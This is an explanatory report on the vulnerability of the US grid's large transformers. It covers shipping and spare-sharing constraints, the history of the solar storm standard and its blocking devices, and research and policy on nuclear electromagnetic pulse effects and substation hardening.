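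When many transformers have to move, the time needed depends heavily on the number of railcars. Suppose utilities need to move 60 spares by rail, every route is already cleared, and each trip takes two weeks, including loading, unloading and the empty return. Three cars would need 20 trips each, or 40 weeks. Ten cars could finish in 12 weeks, or 16 if two were under repair. Even with three cars, the first transformers would arrive within two weeks, but the last would take nearly 40, so whoever sets the order of delivery would decide which regions wait longest.

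With only three cars, the last of the 60 would arrive after about 79 weeks if the routes were not already cleared and the checks took the full nine months. That is still sooner than a new transformer would arrive on average, but nearly half the delay would come from inspections that engineers could have done in advance. Clearing the likely routes now would probably cost little compared with buying more spares.

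Trucks and barges can reduce the load on the railways. If they could carry half of the 60 transformers, three rail cars could move the rest in 20 weeks. Moving a transformer by road requires a trailer with many axles to spread the weight, and permits for bridges and highways. One utility told GAO that moving a large transformer about 275 miles by truck had cost more than $400,000. Another utility's modular trailer for such moves had cost over $1 million. Barges can carry very heavy loads, but most substations aren't on a river, so the last few miles still require a trailer.

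Transformers are easier to move in smaller pieces. Transmission lines carry alternating current in three phases, which are three currents that peak one after another. A three-phase transformer handles all three in one tank, while a set of three single-phase transformers has a separate tank for each. The single-phase units in one well-known design weigh 125,000 pounds each, so many more trucks can carry them. Replacing 60 three-phase transformers this way would mean moving 180 units. With 20 suitable trailers, each making one trip a week, the last unit would arrive after nine weeks. This works only if someone has already bought single-phase spares.

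In 2014 the utility industry set up a group that studied each stage of moving transformers by rail, road and barge. It recommended quicker permits, priority access to vehicles, and joint exercises with the government. ICF reported strong cooperation from the railroads. This cooperation can help utilities get every available railcar, but it doesn't increase the number of cars.

### The quick substitutes

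The Recovery Transformer, or RecX, is the best evidence that replacement can go much faster. The Department of Homeland Security developed it with the Electric Power Research Institute, the manufacturer ABB and the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy. It consists of the three 125,000-pound single-phase units mentioned above, each rated at 200 MVA, and converts between 345,000 and 138,000 volts. In a 2012 trial, crews transported the units, installed them at a CenterPoint substation and had them running in under six days.

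ICF reported that the design could replace more than 90 percent of transformers in its voltage class, the largest class at the highest voltages. This suggests that poor interchangeability is partly a choice, since engineers can design a transformer to fit many sites if buyers ask for one. But the six days began with a finished transformer, a prepared site and crews who knew it was coming. A utility that had to order one after a disaster would join the same manufacturing queue as other buyers.

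The company WattStock proposed a commercial version of the idea, with a national stock of 60 to 100 modular transformers at regional centres that members could rent or buy after a failure. WattStock said five models could cover 60 percent of the most important transmission capacity, and nine more would cover nearly all generator step-up transformers. The Department of Energy gives an installation time of about seven days, although the company gave two to three weeks for shipping and installation. Membership would have cost $0.000067 per kilowatt-hour, or about 70 cents a year for a typical American household.

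Neither design sold in quantity, probably because the utility that pays for one gets only part of the benefit. A utility that buys a conventional spare can use it for its own routine failures, and the spare will match the transformer it replaces. A flexible emergency transformer is most valuable when several utilities lose equipment at once, and much of that value goes to other companies' customers. Compact designs also tend to cost more for their capacity and waste more energy, so they are less attractive for decades of everyday use. Some utilities told GAO they weren't sure regulators would let them charge customers even for ordinary spares.

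Some companies have bought mobile equipment for narrower purposes. Avangrid, an energy company, bought its first mobile transformer in 2024 to back up its wind and solar farms. The company expects that replacing a damaged transformer with the mobile one would take a couple of months, compared with two years for a new one. But Department of Energy officials told GAO that mobile units often differ a great deal from the large transformers at major substations. Mobile units therefore can't replace all of those transformers.

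The department is still paying for research on flexible designs. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026) describes nine projects that the department selected in December 2024 for more than $20 million in federal funding. At the top of the price range, $20 million would buy only two large transformers. The department is also working on an "interchangeability matrix", which should help utilities identify which transformers can replace others. The matrix may do more for readiness in the next few years than the new designs, since it could reveal matches among transformers that utilities already own.

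### Should the government keep its own reserve?

In 2015, Congress told the Department of Energy to draw up a plan for a strategic reserve of large transformers. One proposal called for a federal stock of well over 100. At up to $10 million each, 120 transformers would cost as much as $1.2 billion before storage and transport.

The department reported in 2017 that the "most efficient and effective approach" was to build on what the industry was already doing, according to a press release from Grid Assurance (2017). Grid Assurance praised the decision and stood to gain customers from it. The department preferred voluntary sharing and the existing reliability standards, which require utilities to plan for attacks on their most critical sites and let them include spare equipment in those plans. It also said it would help small utilities join the sharing schemes.

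When GAO asked utilities and manufacturers about a federal reserve six years later, they raised several objections. The government would compete for the same scarce production slots. It would need many different designs to serve the whole country, and storage sites near the utilities that might need them. Officials would have to decide who got a transformer if several utilities lost theirs at once. Some utilities also thought a reserve would duplicate their own schemes.

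The objection about build slots is weaker if the government buys slowly. An order for 120 transformers spread over four years would be 30 a year, or 4 percent of the 750 that the United States bought in 2019. The strain would be greater at the highest voltages, because only a few factories can build those transformers. But government purchases would increase the number of transformers available in an emergency, whereas a scheme that only shares existing spares would not.

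Duplication is also not much of a problem for utilities that belong to no scheme. Some of the smaller ones suggested that the government keep mobile substations to supply their customers until permanent replacements arrived. Others suggested that federal power agencies store privately owned spares on their own land, or that the government compile a national list of spares. A list would be cheap, and it would show how many of the transformers counted in the 116 percent figure could fit where they were needed.

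Choosing which designs to stock is harder. A reserve of conventional transformers might lack the designs needed, while flexible single-phase units like RecX would fit more sites and be easier to move. Buying flexible units would also get around individual utilities' reluctance to pay for equipment that mainly protects others. For a government preparing for many simultaneous losses, they seem the better purchase, even if each transformer costs more.

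In 2024, NIAC proposed a "virtual reserve", with the federal government as buyer of last resort. Utility Dive explained that this would not be a physical stockpile. It would mainly let manufacturers expand with less fear of being left with unsold stock. That might shorten the wait for new transformers over several years, but the reserve would have no spares for a utility that lost ten transformers tomorrow.

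In 2023, GAO recommended that the Department of Energy make one plan to address the transformer shortage and another to bring more utilities into the sharing schemes. Both recommendations were still open in May 2026. Department officials said they had brought utilities and manufacturers together to identify common equipment and were developing a website to share the results, but they gave no target date for the website or for the plan to expand the sharing schemes.

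## How long has protection against solar storms taken?

American regulators first ordered a rule on solar storms in May 2013, and the last equipment it requires is due in January 2028, almost 15 years later. Utilities have four of those years to buy and install the equipment. Regulators, the industry and grid planners spent the rest writing the rule, revising it and studying the grid. A utility can comply without installing anything, so in 2028 most large transformers will probably still have no device to stop the currents that a solar storm drives through them.

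### How a solar storm disturbs a grid

The sun sometimes throws out clouds of charged particles, which take between 17 and 96 hours to reach the Earth, according to *Geomagnetic Disturbance Reliability Standard* (2018), by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid. The particles disturb the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field induces a voltage along the ground. This voltage, which engineers measure in volts per kilometre, is higher when the field changes faster, near the magnetic poles, and over rock that conducts electricity poorly.

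The large transformers at the ends of a long transmission line usually have a neutral point, where the windings of the three phases meet, and a wire connects that point to the ground. The line, the transformers and the ground therefore form a low-resistance loop, and the voltage drives a geomagnetically induced current around it. This current changes so slowly, compared with the grid's 60 cycles a second, that a transformer responds to it as it would to direct current.

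Two formulas give its approximate size:

- voltage = electric field × length of the line
- current = voltage ÷ resistance of the loop

An electric field of 8 volts per kilometre along a 200-kilometre line produces 1,600 volts. If the loop has a resistance of 5 ohms, 320 amperes flow through the neutral, or about 107 in each of the three phases. Only the part of the field parallel to the line drives this current, so a line at right angles to the field would carry almost none of it. Doubling the line's length would double the voltage but not the current, because a longer wire also has more resistance.

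A steel core can carry only a limited amount of magnetic flux, and designers leave a fairly small margin above the normal peak. The direct current shifts the flux in one direction, so the core reaches its limit, or saturates, during one half of every cycle. Each time, the transformer draws a sharp pulse of extra current, and some of the flux leaks out of the core into the tank and steel supports.

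The stray flux heats those parts and can damage nearby insulation. The current pulses contain harmonics, currents at multiples of the grid's normal frequency, which can overheat generators or cause relays to disconnect healthy equipment. Saturated transformers also absorb a lot of reactive power, the back-and-forth flow of energy that sustains magnetic fields and helps hold up the voltage. Operators supply much of it from banks of capacitors. If harmonics cause relays to disconnect the capacitors just as the transformers need more reactive power, the voltage can collapse across a whole region.

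In March 1989, a solar storm collapsed Quebec's power grid and left 6 million people without power for nine hours, according to Huey, in *Transmission System Planned Performance For Geomagnetic Disturbance Events*. The collapse took 92 seconds, according to the Secure the Grid Coalition (2025), a campaign group that wants blocking devices on thousands of transformers. Power came back within hours because most of the equipment had survived. A quick collapse can even spare transformers, since saturation stops once the alternating voltage is gone. Slower heating is a greater concern for lead times, because it can ruin a transformer's insulation, and the utility may then have to replace the transformer. The same storm badly damaged a step-up transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey.

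The 8 volts per kilometre in the example comes from TPL-007, the US standard for solar storms. It represents a once-in-a-century storm at Quebec's latitude, over its poorly conducting rock. Planners elsewhere multiply it by one factor for latitude, between 0.1 and 1.0, and another for the ground, between 0.21 and 1.17. The coalition puts the result at about 2 volts per kilometre in the central United States. The same line there would carry 80 amperes in the neutral, or about 27 per phase.

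Under the standard, a transformer's owner must study its heating if the calculated current reaches 75 amperes per phase. The transformers in the Quebec example exceed that level by more than 40 percent, while those in the central United States reach about a third of it. This line would need a field of about 5.6 volts per kilometre to trigger a study.

### From the blackout to the last deadline

The first federal order came 24 years after the Quebec blackout. Most of the later dates below come from NERC's *Petition for Approval of Proposed Reliability Standard TPL-007-4* (2020) and the implementation plan attached to it. (NERC is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, whose standards need FERC's approval.)

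| Date | Step | Years since the first order |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | FERC orders NERC to write standards for solar storms | 0 |
| January 2015 | NERC submits TPL-007 | 1.7 |
| September 2016 | FERC approves it and orders changes | 3.4 |
| November 2018 | FERC approves a revision and orders more changes | 5.5 |
| February 2020 | NERC submits the current version | 6.7 |
| January 2022 | Studies of transformer heating due | 8.6 |
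| January 2023 | Assessments of the whole system due | 9.6 |
| January 2024 | Corrective plans due | 10.6 |
| January 2026 | Non-hardware fixes due | 12.6 |
| January 2028 | Hardware due | 14.6 |

The last two dates apply to a utility that finished its corrective plan on its due date. Under the standard, utilities have a year after an assessment to write the plan, then two years from the plan to make non-hardware fixes and four years from the plan to make hardware fixes.

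FERC and NERC took more than three years to agree on the first version of the standard, and utilities' corrective plans were not due for another seven. Even if manufacturers had had thousands of blocking devices in stock in 2013, no utility would have been required to have a plan for using them until more than ten years later.

Protection has taken this long partly because of how the United States makes these rules. FERC can order NERC to submit a standard and can send it back for changes, but NERC drafts the text and the industry votes on it. The first version set no deadlines for carrying out corrective plans, so FERC told NERC in 2016 to add them. The next version let utilities extend those deadlines themselves and required no corrective plans for very strong local fields. FERC objected to both points in November 2018, and NERC submitted the changes 15 months later.

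Utilities had some preparations in place sooner. The 2013 order called for standards in two stages, and the first, which covered operating procedures, took effect in 2015. Procedures require training and paperwork but no new equipment.

Some hardware will probably arrive after 2028. A utility can ask for more time if something outside its control delays the work, but it now needs approval before it misses the deadline. NERC's list of acceptable reasons includes permits, equipment lead times and trouble acquiring land. If a plan calls for replacing a vulnerable transformer, the average lead time of about two and a half years would take more than half of the four years allowed, not counting transport and installation.

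Planners must also repeat their assessments every five years. If a planner first finds a weakness in an assessment finished in January 2028, the corrective plan would be due in January 2029 and the hardware in January 2033, almost 20 years after the first order.

The standard covers 1,965 registered entities, according to PRIA's *Power Grid Braces for Solar Storms in Routine Data Extension* (2026), a summary of a FERC notice. FERC estimates that the compliance paperwork takes each entity about 40 hours a year and costs all of them together about $5 million. The estimate excludes equipment, and the same amount would buy only ten blocking devices.

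### What a blocking device does

The main component of a neutral blocking device is a capacitor, which lets alternating current through but stops direct current. The best-known American model, Emprimus's SolidGround, starts blocking when it detects about 5 amperes in the neutral. The coalition gives a price of about $500,000, a twentieth of the cost of the most expensive large transformers. The device is a standard product, so a factory could build it on an assembly line and a utility could order many at once without designing each for its site.

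No public count of installed devices appears to exist. The Secure the Grid Coalition names three American users: American Transmission Company, the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency that sells hydroelectric power. The coalition wants to show that the technology is proven, so it would probably name more utilities if many had bought it. The number in service is likely a tiny fraction of the 6,000 the coalition wants.

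The installed devices seem to work. MRO's *Protecting the Grid from Solar Storms* describes one that the Western Area Power Administration installed in September 2022. During a later storm that lasted about twelve hours, it detected rising current and blocked it four times. The storm rated G3 on the US government's five-level scale, well below the worst.

The Department of Energy bought several devices and installed them on a closely monitored part of the grid to test whether blocking the current at one transformer pushes it into others, a common objection. The department, the manufacturer and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, analysed more than 90 occasions when the devices operated. According to the coalition, the current in the protected neutral fell to zero, the total across the network also fell, and only a little current moved to nearby transformers.

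Blocking the current through one transformer can increase the current through a neighboring one, even when the total falls. Suppose 1,000 volts drives current through a loop that ends in two identical transformers side by side. Each has a 2-ohm path to ground, and the rest of the loop has a resistance of 4 ohms. Together the two transformers have a resistance of 1 ohm, so 200 amperes flow, 100 through each. If a device blocks one of them, the loop's resistance rises from 5 ohms to 6 and the total current drops to 167 amperes, but all of it goes through the other transformer, whose current rises by two thirds. A utility can avoid this by protecting both, but it still has to study where the current will go before it chooses which transformers to equip.

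Other countries may be moving faster. Secure the Grid Coalition's *Addendum to STG Coalition Speed to Power RFI Response* (2026) quotes a Chinese paper as reporting that most grounded transformers in substations at 220,000 volts and above "are mostly considered to install" capacitor blocking devices. The wording doesn't make clear how many China has installed. China's long direct-current transmission lines can also send stray direct current through the ground in ordinary operation, so its utilities have a reason to buy these devices even without a solar storm.

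### The storm of May 2024

The strongest recent test came on 10–12 May 2024, when a storm reached G5, the top of the scale. Huey, an engineer at the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, calls it the largest in more than two decades. The North American grid stayed stable, though some alarms went off and some operators reduced power output, as their procedures required. Relays disconnected harmonic filters on a 345,000-volt line in western Canada, and harmonics may also have contributed to the loss of a 110,000-volt line and a bank of capacitors. A SolidGround device at one substation operated more than a dozen times, according to *Speed to Power on a Firm Foundation*, a report for the coalition (Waller and Ellsworth, 2025).

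Utilities can fairly cite the May 2024 storm as evidence that a grid with very few blocking devices can get through a G5 storm, but G5 has no upper limit and includes much stronger storms. The grid also lost a few filters and capacitors, a mild version of what brought down Quebec's grid. With so few losses, the storm gave little indication of how much more the grid could have taken.

### Six thousand devices or a few?

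The coalition wants devices on about 6,000 transformers whose designs it considers high-risk, and it estimates the total cost at $3 billion to $4 billion. In 2018, Scott McBride of Idaho National Laboratory gave the Senate a preliminary estimate of less than $4 billion to protect the most critical transformers. Six thousand is 88 percent of the Department of Energy's higher count of large transformers, so the devices would cover a large part of the fleet even if that count is too low.

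The standard takes a narrower approach. Planners model the whole grid, owners study the transformers that would carry the most current, and utilities then fix the weaknesses they find. A fix can be new equipment, a change to relay settings or an operating procedure. Under such a procedure, operators who receive a storm warning can postpone maintenance, start extra generators and reduce the load on vulnerable transformers so they run cooler and can tolerate more heating.

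In March 2026 the coalition and its sponsor, a Washington think tank, asked FERC to have utilities assess their transformers against a far stronger field and to let them recover the cost of protection from customers. NERC urged FERC to refuse, arguing that its own standards were sufficient, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Pushes Back on GIC Complaint* (2026). FERC denied the complaint later that year. A concurring statement in FERC's *Docket No. EL26-49-000* (2026) praised the work done under the standards but urged NERC and the industry to keep improving how they monitor, model and limit the effects of storms.

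Much of the dispute is about how strong a storm to prepare for. The Center for Security Policy and Secure the Grid Coalition's *Complaint and Petition* (2026) proposed 85 volts per kilometre, but that figure comes from an international standard for the slow part of a nuclear pulse, and TPL-007 covers only natural storms. The coalition argues more convincingly that TPL-007's 8 volts per kilometre is too low even for solar storms. NERC derived that figure from magnetic measurements in northern Europe between 1993 and 2013, averaged over squares about 500 kilometres wide. Waller and Ellsworth are wrong that no major storm occurred in those years, since the storms of October 2003 blacked out part of Malmö in Sweden. Still, two decades is a short record from which to estimate a once-in-a-century event.

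The coalition also cites US Geological Survey research that found fields of 19 to 22 volts per kilometre in parts of the eastern United States during the 1989 storm. The grids there did not collapse, but Quebec's did, in a field that Waller and Ellsworth put at about 2 volts per kilometre. A strong local field evidently doesn't determine what happens to a large grid. For example, if a 200-kilometre line crosses 20 kilometres with a field of 20 volts per kilometre and 180 kilometres with a field of 2, the total is 760 volts, an average of only 3.8 volts per kilometre. But averaging can hide a danger to equipment inside the strong patch. FERC accepted part of this criticism in 2016 and told NERC not to rely on averages alone. Utilities must now also study a local peak of 12 volts per kilometre, before scaling, with a heating threshold of 85 amperes per phase.

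The two sides also focus on different harms. The 75-ampere threshold, which NERC raised from 15 amperes while developing the standard, is for heating. The coalition replies that its high-risk transformers begin to saturate at 2 to 5 amperes per phase, and that thousands of them producing harmonics together could bring down the grid long before any one overheats. The standard does require planners to check for voltage collapse, assuming that harmonics have already disconnected some capacitors and lines. Whether that check is good enough depends on how well planners can predict which equipment will disconnect, and storms strong enough to test those predictions are rare.

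The coalition also complains that operating procedures don't keep the current out. If operators add reactive power to hold up the voltage, the transformers stay in service and saturated for longer, which could turn a short blackout into lasting damage. The standard permits operators to cut off customers to prevent a wider collapse. But they may have to decide quickly, because the spacecraft that measure an approaching storm directly usually give less than an hour's notice of its strength.

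Waller and Ellsworth add that circuit breakers might fail if operators tried to shut lines down during a storm. A breaker interrupts alternating current as it passes through zero, and a large enough direct current can keep the total current from reaching zero. This seems unlikely on a busy line in a storm of benchmark strength. The direct current in the Quebec example was 107 amperes per phase, while a heavily loaded high-voltage line may carry 1,000 amperes or more of alternating current. The risk is greater on lightly loaded lines, and greater still in a nuclear pulse, which could drive roughly ten times as much direct current.

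The coalition exaggerates the economic case for the devices, but the case has some merit. It compares their cost with losses of $0.6 trillion to $2.6 trillion from an extreme storm and claims that benefits would exceed costs by more than 500 to 1. That ratio treats the storm as certain and uses the upper part of the range. If such a storm has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $6 billion to $26 billion a year. The devices would still pay for themselves within a year if they prevented most of that loss. Buying the full set would be a much worse investment if procedures and a few hundred well-placed devices could prevent nearly as much.

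A utility's own incentives are weaker because much of the benefit would go to other companies' customers, as with flexible emergency transformers. The Secure the Grid Coalition attributes the small number of sales to the lack of a requirement. It is also promoting a model state law that would require utilities to survey their transformers but not to install anything, and a New Hampshire committee heard a version in January 2026, according to the coalition's *SAVE America's Transformers*.

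If FERC had started a new rule in March 2026 and moved at the pace of the first, the last hardware would have been due in late 2040. Equipping 6,000 transformers in the final four years would mean installing about 29 devices a week. Letting utilities charge customers for devices they choose to install would avoid much of the wait, because nobody would have to agree on a new benchmark storm first. Utilities could begin with the transformers that existing studies show would carry the most current. Protecting 600 of them would cost $300 million to $400 million at the coalition's prices, and utilities would learn how quickly crews can do the work.

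## Why is so little of the grid protected against a nuclear electromagnetic pulse?

No federal rule requires American utilities to protect their equipment against a nuclear pulse, and few appear to have done it. Utilities don't have to report such work, so nobody can give an exact number, according to Humphreys's *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats* (2022), written for the Congressional Research Service. Manufacturing is less of an obstacle than it is for transformers, since most of the parts are ordinary metal enclosures, surge protectors and fibre-optic cables. But experts have argued for two decades about how much damage a pulse would do, and many in the industry think the government should pay for defence against an act of war.

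### What the three parts of the pulse do

A nuclear weapon that explodes at very high altitude doesn't directly harm people on the ground, but it produces a three-part electromagnetic pulse over a huge area. Most of the figures below come from Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*.

| Part | Strength at the worst place on the ground | Timing | Main danger |
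|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Up to 50,000 volts per metre | Rises in 2.5 billionths of a second and ends within about a millionth | Relays, control systems and communications |
| E2 | About 100 volts per metre | From a millionth to a hundredth of a second | Little on the transmission grid |
| E3 | Tens of volts per kilometre | From one second to several minutes | Voltage collapse, and possibly damage to large transformers |

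E1 comes from gamma rays, which knock electrons off air molecules. The electrons turn in the Earth's magnetic field and emit an intense burst of radio energy. This burst can reach everything within line of sight of the explosion, an area of about three million square miles, though in most places it is much weaker than where it is strongest.

Some of the burst passes through the walls of a substation's control building and strikes the relays directly. The copper cables that connect the relays to equipment outside are a greater danger, because they act as antennas and carry a surge into the relays. A damaged relay might open a breaker and cut off a healthy line, or fail to open one during a fault and let equipment burn. Old electromechanical relays resist the pulse very well, but utilities have largely replaced them with digital ones.

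E2 resembles lightning, and most researchers think that existing lightning protection can handle it. Some warn that E1 could destroy that protection first.

The explosion also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which produces E3. At 50 volts per kilometre, E3 is a million times weaker than the strongest E1. But the voltage adds up along the length of a transmission line, so over long lines E3 drives the same kind of current through transformers as a solar storm. Neutral blocking devices can stop that current, but they don't protect the relays.

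### Months of darkness or a regional blackout?

Nobody has seen what a nuclear electromagnetic pulse does to a modern grid. In 1962 an American nuclear test knocked out strings of streetlights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away, and Soviet tests over Kazakhstan reportedly damaged communications and power supplies. A treaty ended these tests in 1963, before utilities had digital relays, so researchers have had to rely on computer models and laboratory tests.

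Congress set up a commission on the threat, usually called the EMP Commission, in its defence act for 2001. It published reports until 2017, and its members generally described a pulse as a danger to the country's existence. The commission warned that E3 could overheat so many large transformers that major parts of the grid would be unusable for months or longer.

In April 2016 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) began a three-year study with 63 utilities. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) describes its methods. Engineers injected surges into relays through their terminals, exposed other relays to a simulated pulse, and measured how well real control buildings kept out radio signals. They then modelled the surge that each relay on the grid would receive, and counted the relay as damaged or disrupted if that surge exceeded what relays had survived in the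 laboratory.

The relays tolerated the direct pulse better than the engineers expected. But they failed at lower injected voltages than expected, and in the model, cables delivered higher voltages. Control buildings varied a lot in how well they shielded the equipment inside. A metal building closed on all six sides, including the floor, performed best and protected the relays inside well enough from the direct pulse.

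EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* reports that an E1 pulse of 25,000 volts per metre would damage or disrupt relays at about 5 percent of transmission line ends, and one of 50,000 volts per metre at about 15 percent. For E3, the researchers simulated explosions over 11 locations with a peak field of 35 volts per kilometre. In these simulations, several states could lose power together, but widespread transformer damage was unlikely. Horton said the findings did not support the belief that a pulse could black out the whole country for years.

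EPRI expected the grid to recover about as quickly as it has from other large blackouts, provided that utilities had already protected their electronics against E1, which hardly any have done. Without that protection, EPRI found, damaged electronics could significantly slow recovery. The study also left out power plants, local distribution lines, and the gas and telephone networks that the grid depends on.

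The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of more than 360 members from the military, government, universities and industry, criticized the study in August 2019. Its *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* praised EPRI for testing relays at all, but argued that EPRI's assumptions were optimistic at almost every step.

One of their best points concerned the relays. A contractor for the EMP Commission had reported in 2003 that relays began to malfunction at 3,000 to 5,000 volts, whereas EPRI's relays malfunctioned at 15,000 to 80,000. Lowering the threshold from 15,000 volts to 5,000 could easily multiply the number of failures several times. For example, if surges across the grid follow an exponential distribution, in which small ones are common and large ones rare, and 5 percent of relays receive more than 15,000 volts, then 37 percent would receive more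 than 5,000. Real surges won't follow that curve exactly.

The commission tested older relay models, and newer ones may be tougher. EPRI didn't name the models it tested or study how common each is among the million or more relays in service. The public evidence therefore can't show which set of tests better represents today's grid.

The task force also objected that EPRI had modelled a single weapon, exploding in a way that would not produce the strongest possible pulse. For E1, this objection mainly affects the 5 percent estimate, because the 15 percent estimate used the peak field from the international standard. For E3, the task force preferred a peak of 85 volts per kilometre, which the EMP Commission had derived from the Soviet tests and the Secure the Grid Coalition later took to FERC. In January 2021 the Department of Energy published a benchmark of 50 volts per kilometre for possible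 future threats and put existing threats at 25. EPRI's figure of 35 was above the official estimate for existing threats but well below the critics' 85.

EPRI predicted that the grid covering the eastern United States would disconnect 27,870 megawatts of demand in the worst case. The task force called this "optimistic in the extreme", because the Northeast blackout of 2003 cut off more than 70,000 megawatts after power lines touched overgrown trees. If such a small failure could spread so far, thousands of simultaneous relay failures could presumably spread further. But in 2003 most customers had power again within about two days, because the equipment was intact. How long a blackout lasts depends much more on what equipment the pulse damages than on how many people lose power in the first minute.

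Both sides had reasons to favor the conclusions they reached. The task force noted that utilities fund EPRI and accused it of a history of producing research that supported the industry's preferred policies. But the task force also treated the EMP Commission's work as the most accurate available and wanted the government to adopt all of the commission's recommendations. The task force's criticism is strongest on what EPRI left out, while later evidence mostly supports EPRI on large transformers.

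### Would E3 destroy large transformers?

The EMP Commission predicted a blackout lasting months largely because it expected transformers to overheat, so the duration of E3 matters as much as its strength. In the Department of Energy's published formula, the field peaks about 25 seconds after the explosion, reverses direction after about a minute and is almost gone after three minutes. Horton compared this to passing a hand through a candle flame, which does no harm unless the hand stays there (EPRI Journal, 2017).

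A simple model shows how much a pulse's short duration limits the heating of a transformer. If the transformer carries a constant induced current, a steel part inside it reaches a fraction 1 − exp(−t/τ) of its final temperature rise after time t, where τ depends on the part. For a part with τ of ten minutes, two minutes of current produces only 18 percent of the final rise, while an hour produces nearly all of it. To reach the same temperature, a two-minute pulse would need to heat the part about five and a half times as intensely as a long storm. A field of 50 volts per kilometre is about six times as strong as the 8 volts per kilometre in the US standard for solar storms. If heating rises in proportion to current, a two-minute pulse at 50 volts per kilometre would heat this part about as much as a long storm at 8.

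That comparison applies only where the pulse is strongest. EPRI's *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022) puts the area of peak field in the new benchmark at about 1,000 square kilometres, or roughly 36 kilometres across. Most of a 200-kilometre line would lie in a weaker field.

The 2022 study repeated the earlier simulations with 89 models of how transformers heat up, instead of five. The researchers assumed that the grid stayed up throughout the pulse, which is the worst case for heating because a voltage collapse would end the saturation. At the worst of the 11 locations, a peak of 50 volts per kilometre put 8 transformers at risk of damage. The older field, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, put 49 at risk even though its peak was only 35, because it covered a much larger area and its direction changed over time. The number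 at risk had risen since 2019 almost entirely because of one transformer design among the 89.

EPRI concluded that E3 was unlikely to cause hundreds of large transformers to fail immediately. According to Humphreys, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory also expected far fewer losses than the EMP Commission had, and voltage collapse is the greater worry in several studies. Losing 49 large transformers would still be serious, since replacing them from spares could take up to a year, but it would not leave most of the country waiting for replacements.

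The heating studies don't cover damage from E1, which might ruin a transformer differently. A very fast surge spreads unevenly through a coil, so the first few turns can take most of the voltage, and the paper insulation between them may break down. According to *Modeling Failure of Electrical Transformers due to Effects of a HEMP Event*, testing whole transformers for this would cost too much because designs vary widely and each would need many tests.

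Sandia National Laboratories, which is also federal, therefore planned to model the voltage inside the windings, have the manufacturer ABB calculate the stress on the insulation, and test samples of oil-soaked paper to find how often they fail. Clem, Wang and Kotulski describe a transformer model and insulation tests. The voltage estimate is uncertain because the size of the surge depends on things like the height of the line and the resistance of the soil, which engineers often don't know precisely. Sandia is also developing arresters that respond within nanoseconds, according to its *About the Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Mitigation Research Area*.

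Power plants may be more vulnerable than large transformers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Study probes risks to power plants from electromagnetic pulse* describes how a team led from Oak Ridge measured radio and television signals entering a hydroelectric plant and used computer models to scale the measurements up to the strength of a pulse. The team found more vulnerabilities than it had expected, especially in exposed equipment outside the building, and warned that grounding good enough for lightning might not be good enough for E1. Damage to hydroelectric plants would matter for recovery because operators usually use them to restart a dead grid.

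Other federal researchers have tested individual parts. Sanabria, Bowman and colleagues applied pulses of 20,000 to 80,000 volts to the coils that release circuit breakers (*Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Effects on Trip Coils*, 2020). Bowman, Baca and Guttromson tested smaller breakers as part of a campaign to identify which power plant components need protection (*EMP Testing of UL489 Circuit Breakers*, 2022). Engineers can use such results without knowing how bad a national blackout would be.

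### Hardening one substation

EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects* describes work at 19 American substations. Each project starts with an assessment, in which engineers test the site's relays, battery chargers and other electronics, measure how much of a radio signal gets into the control building, and build a three-dimensional computer model of the lines, cables and equipment. The model shows where a surge would exceed what the electronics can take. Engineers then design the protection in detail and test it after installation.

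Most designs combine several changes:

- **Shielding.** Crews add metal to the control building or put the relays in a metal enclosure inside it. Seams and cable openings need care, because a gap can let the pulse in.
- **Surge protectors and filters.** These divert or block a surge where a cable reaches a relay.
- **Cables.** Fibre-optic cables carry signals as light, so they don't pick up a surge. Where copper has to stay, crews can wrap it in a metal shield and ground both ends.
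- **Bonding and grounding.** Crews connect metal parts with short, wide conductors that give very fast currents an easy path to the ground.

CenterPoint Energy, the Texas utility that also tested the Recovery Transformer, was the first to finish its pilot. It put its relays in a shielded module inside the control building, and the electronics that measure current and voltage in shielded boxes at the circuit breakers. Fibre-optic cables connect the two. EPRI found that the system could withstand a field of 50,000 volts per metre. In November 2020, about a year and a half after the pilots began, CenterPoint's was the only one of the 19 in service. Another 14 had finished their assessments and moved on to design.

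The costs are still unclear, and one purpose of the pilots was to gather realistic figures. The studies Humphreys reviewed describe shielding and grounding control cables as relatively inexpensive. Horton said the military's methods cost far more and were never meant for substations. Engineers who do this work often say that building protection into a new facility adds a few percent to its cost, while adding it later costs several times as much. At 5 percent, protection would add $150,000 to the cost of a hypothetical control building priced at $3 million with its equipment. That is a small fraction of the price of one large transformer, but utilities have published little that would confirm such a figure for substations.

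Protection is cheaper in a new substation because the utility has to buy a building and lay cables anyway, so it can choose a six-sided metal building and run fibre before anything on the site is live. In an existing substation, engineers have to assess a layout that may have changed many times since it was built. Crews then have to replace cables and rewire relays that are protecting energised lines, so they must take equipment out of service in stages and test each circuit before putting it back. A badly chosen filter could also distort the readings a relay depends on, which would make the grid less reliable every day for the sake of protection against a rare attack.

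Utilities could avoid much of this work by adding protection whenever they replace relays. Digital relays usually last 15 to 20 years. If utilities began doing this in 2027 and replaced a twentieth of their relays each year, half would have protection by 2037 and all by 2047. Starting with the substations that matter most would bring much of the benefit sooner, but outages are hardest to schedule there.

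### Seven years of federal policy

In March 2019 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to assess the threat of an electromagnetic pulse, share what they knew with industry and test ways to protect equipment. The Department of Energy had a year to develop benchmarks for the strength of the pulse. It published them after 22 months, describing them as "a first step in a long conversation", but did not say how much protection anyone needed.

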